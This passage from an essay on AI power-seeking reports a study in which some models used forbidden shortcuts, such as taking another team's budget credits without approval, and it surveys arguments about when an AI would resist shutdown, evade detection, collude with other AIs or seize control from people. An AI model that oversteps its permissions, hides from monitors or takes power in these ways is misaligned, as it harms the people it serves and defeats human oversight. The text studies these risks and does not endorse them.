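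The low rates suggest that these models had no strong, lasting goal that extra access would have served, or at least none that they acted on. The models could always succeed at these tasks without more access, so the rates don't show what would happen if a model needed more access to succeed.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied this. It gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The model could reduce the service's costs and request more money, or it could take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, and every model did each version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

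The models used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows how often they did so in six of the eight versions.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

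This pattern partly fits the argument about the remaining chance of failure. While the official procedure worked, the models completed about 99 per cent of the tasks, so a shortcut could raise their success rate very little. When the official procedure was blocked, the shortcut was often the only way to succeed, and the models used it about nine times as often. In most of the shortcut cases the researchers reviewed, the model had tried the official procedure first.

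The models accepted failure more often than a single-minded maximiser would. In more than 80 per cent of runs where the official procedure was blocked, they did not use the shortcut. Some may not have found it, but others reported the problem and stopped.

Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is weak evidence against the model. An expected-utility maximiser should be more willing to break a rule when success is more valuable. However, the researchers raised the stakes only when the official procedure worked, and a shortcut could then improve the chance of success by at most about one percentage point. Raising the stakes with the procedure blocked would be a better test.

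The version with a useless shortcut provides the clearest evidence on whether models seek more capability than a task needs. The models were allowed to take the extra credits or access, which wouldn't help with the task, and did so once in 210 runs. An agent with a lasting goal of its own might have taken them anyway in case they proved useful later, but the tasks were short and gave a model few ways to carry anything forward. The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against users' wishes.

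Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 used none. In a follow-up on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Adding a reminder of the policy to the task reduced this to 4, so much of the behaviour depended on how clearly the instructions ruled it out.

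In the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were both 500 credits short with the official procedure blocked. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

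## How much capability, and at whose expense

An agent can have a reason to gain some capability but not a great deal, and it can gain a great deal without taking it from anyone. A broom that fetches a spare pail from an empty shed gains a little at nobody's expense. If it takes the pail from Mickey instead, it gains no more, but Mickey loses his pail. If it pumps water from the sea through miles of pipe, it gains far more, and Mickey may lose nothing. Predictions of catastrophe depend on an agent both seeking a great deal of capability and taking it from people.

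### From some power to power over everyone

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a leading argument for such a prediction in 2021. As Thorstad presents it, the argument makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, which have the goals people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
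4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". If so, a misaligned agent has some reason to seek power, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that don't give an agent this reason.

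Thorstad replies that the argument needs much more than Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things. It needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which adds that they would pursue these things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad, like most people, hopes to be paid every month, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Fear of failure only partly explains this, since most people don't find world domination appealing.

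People avoid robbing banks partly because it would harm others. But the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that most people would probably take an easy opportunity to become vastly richer. So the bank example is better evidence that agents might not take power from people than that they won't seek much power.

An agent would have to be badly misaligned to accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals. One that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. Catastrophic underweighting means that the agent cares far too little about people losing their power. Rapid swamping means that the agent may care a good deal about this, but can achieve so much of some other goal that the gain outweighs the loss. Suppose an agent gives human disempowerment a value of −1,000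 and each paperclip a value of 0.001. It would accept disempowerment if that gained it more than a million paperclips. It would never do so if the total value it placed on paperclips could not exceed 500.

Thorstad accepts that simple systems have learned to pursue the wrong things. One agent was meant to keep tomatoes watered, but its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. He expects advanced systems to understand their instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do,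 because a model's stated preferences may have little effect on its actions, as Zhou and Ackerman found in their writing competition.

Thorstad also denies that results about avoiding shutdown establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues proved that certain agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The proof would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the AI would try. To show that it would try, one would have to argue that the AI must disempower everyone to avoid shutdown, or that it wants to keep its options open so badly that it would cause a catastrophe to do so.

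How far an agent must go to avoid shutdown depends on its goal and its surroundings. A broom that has to fill a cauldron by sunset could hide in the cellar until Mickey stopped looking for it. If it had to keep the cauldron full for a thousand years, hiding would leave a much larger chance of failure, so the broom would have more reason to remove anyone who might find it.

### Seizing control or cooperating

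An agent that could try to seize control also has to consider what it would get by cooperating. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats this comparison as the key to predicting whether an AI would start a conflict. Let C be the agent's expected utility if it cooperates, S its utility if it seizes control, and F its utility if it tries and fails. If F is below S, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success, q, meets the condition

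q > (C − F)/(S − F).

The earlier rule for gambles covers the case where F is 0. With C at 0.6 and S at 1, the agent needs a 60 per cent chance of success. If F is 0.4, perhaps because other copies of the agent would carry on working after a failure, it needs only a one-in-three chance.

Shulman concludes that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, because such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. If people can't build reliably safe AI, he suggests building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by seizing control. The later proposals to pay an AI to cooperate rely on the same comparison. His argument covers an AI that is indifferent to people, but it is reassuring only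 if success is uncertain and cooperation gives the AI much of what it wants.

People's fear of a conflict can make cooperation less attractive to an AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that people who expect a misaligned AI to turn against them will try to shut it down first. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance of this, and that shutdown would give it a utility of 0. Its expected utility from cooperating then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so with F at 0 it would attempt a takeover with only a 31 per cent chance of success.

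Punishing failed attempts lowers F and so discourages them, but it can also make later attempts more likely to succeed. Redwood Research discusses a scenario in which developers repeatedly catch an AI misbehaving and train it to stop. The training makes the AI more careful to avoid detection without changing its goals.

In 2025 Carlsmith wrote that some of his earlier work had been too vague about instrumental convergence, because an AI with some incentive to seek power may have stronger incentives not to. He now lists three groups of conditions:

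- **Agency.** The AI makes plans, carries them out consistently, and considers plans for gaining power that people don't want it to have.
- **Motivation.** It cares about results over a long enough period to gain the power and use it.
- **Incentives.** Seeking power is its best option overall.

He expects ordinary AI development to produce agents that meet the first two conditions, or come close. He thinks the third is much less certain, even for superintelligent AI.

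Carlsmith's version of the comparison also counts how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do to gain power. In his example, an employee thinks she has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company, after which she would have to live on the run. Suppose keeping her job is worth 0.4 to her, getting away with the money is worth 1, and getting caught is worth 0. The attempt is worth 0.5, so she makes it. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success to 0.7, the attempt is worth only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and she keeps her job. But if the theft were certain to succeed, it would be worth 0.7, and she would steal despite her scruples. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank must be stronger than hers, since they outweigh the whole gain.

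### When control is easy to get

Carlsmith suggests that the traditional case for expecting a takeover makes most sense for an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a method that avoids anything it strongly dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for having control, rather than its best alternative, would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

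An AI with many methods available can get around some scruples but not others. If it dislikes lying, it can look for a method that requires no lies, but if it dislikes people losing control, no method will help, because every successful takeover has that result. Thorstad's doubts are therefore more persuasive about an AI that cares what happens to people than about one that has only learned to avoid particular methods.

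Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about power in general. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position. Real agents will almost certainly never have absolute power, but near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Many pairs of options can't be compared using his rankings, but this matters less when one option lets the agent achieve almost anything it might want.

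He therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers that have a good chance of getting it. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good, which have little to gain from a gamble, and for cases where seeking power has very large downsides. He also assumes that the agent has no strong aversion to power itself.

Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". This is a good reply to anyone reassured by even odds, such as those Gallow found for a choice between two acts. But even odds for a random agent don't show how likely a real one is to seek power. Tarsney would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off.

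He also distinguishes three reasons why an AI's success might be catastrophic. Humanity's loss of power might be terrible in itself, the AI might use its power for destructive goals, or it might harm people in order to gain or keep power. An AI with benign goals and harmless methods would raise only the first concern.

Bostrom likewise expects unlimited expansion mainly from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand with very little effort. If such an agent can't rule out other superintelligences elsewhere, it faces strategic questions that he thinks nobody fully understands.

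Easy expansion into empty space need not harm anyone, but Bostrom argues that even an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could have reason to harm people. People might threaten it, and their bodies contain matter that it could use. It might cooperate for as long as cooperation led to more digits, then destroy people as soon as it expected that to produce more. Years of good behaviour from such an agent would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it became much stronger.

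### Power that others can share

Tarsney's definition of power doesn't require one agent's gain to be another's loss. In Tarsney's example, everyone in a group ordering pizza wants mushrooms and green peppers but would accept any other toppings that someone suggested. Each person has absolute power over the pizza, and the others' power doesn't reduce it.

When agents want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, meaning that more for one leaves less for another. Mickey and the broom have no conflict while both want the cauldron full. Once Mickey wants the broom to stop, the broom can be sure of succeeding only if he can't stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when agents would have reason to disempower others.

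Any number of agents can use the same mathematical proof, but only one can burn a particular barrel of oil. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how great abundance could affect conflict, argues that agents have less reason to fight over resources as information goods, such as proofs, become more important and some of their desires are satisfied. They could also lose far more in a war than they would gain from a larger share of resources.

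Even slight concern for others may stop an agent from destroying them. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses a critic's comparison with nation-states, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor because they may also care a little about people elsewhere. Suppose an AI's utility is the share of the universe's resources it controls, plus 0.001 if humanity survives. It would spare humanity if that meant giving up less than a thousandth of those resources, and the Earth contains far less than that. But it could spare people and still leave them no control over their future. If it thought they might interfere with its larger plans, it might not spare them at all.

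People might also have something to trade. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans and can either trade with them or steal from them. Unlimited theft would reduce the AI's future income by driving away anyone able to flee. Even when people are trapped, the AI takes only part of what they produce. People can also threaten to produce no more than they need to survive, which forces a patient AI to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal. This protection depends on people producing something the AI wants, and it disappears if the AI could get more by taking over their land and energy and doing the work itself.

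### A world with many strong agents

In a world with many powerful agents, like the human world today, even the strongest can't expect anything close to absolute power. Seeking it is risky and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney accepts that instrumental convergence may then be of little use for predicting how AI agents will behave. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* makes a related objection. People already live among powerful agents who don't fully share their values, so an argument that such differences lead to violent takeover would wrongly imply the same of those agents.

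Rivalry between AIs could stop any one of them from taking over and still leave people without control. Carlsmith points out that several AIs might take over together because they share a goal or make a deal that benefits each of them. They could also act separately. If people asked one company's AI to help stop another's, it might start pursuing its own goals too.

Carlsmith calls humanity globally vulnerable if it stays in power only because people successfully restrict what AIs can do, or because the AIs choose not to take over. He thinks people may well be able to avoid creating a single AI that could easily take over alone, but he expects the current path to superintelligent agents to lead to some form of global vulnerability. AIs that care only about short tasks could provide some protection, for example by searching code for hidden vulnerabilities or judging whether another AI's proposed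 action is dangerous, since neither job requires long-term goals.
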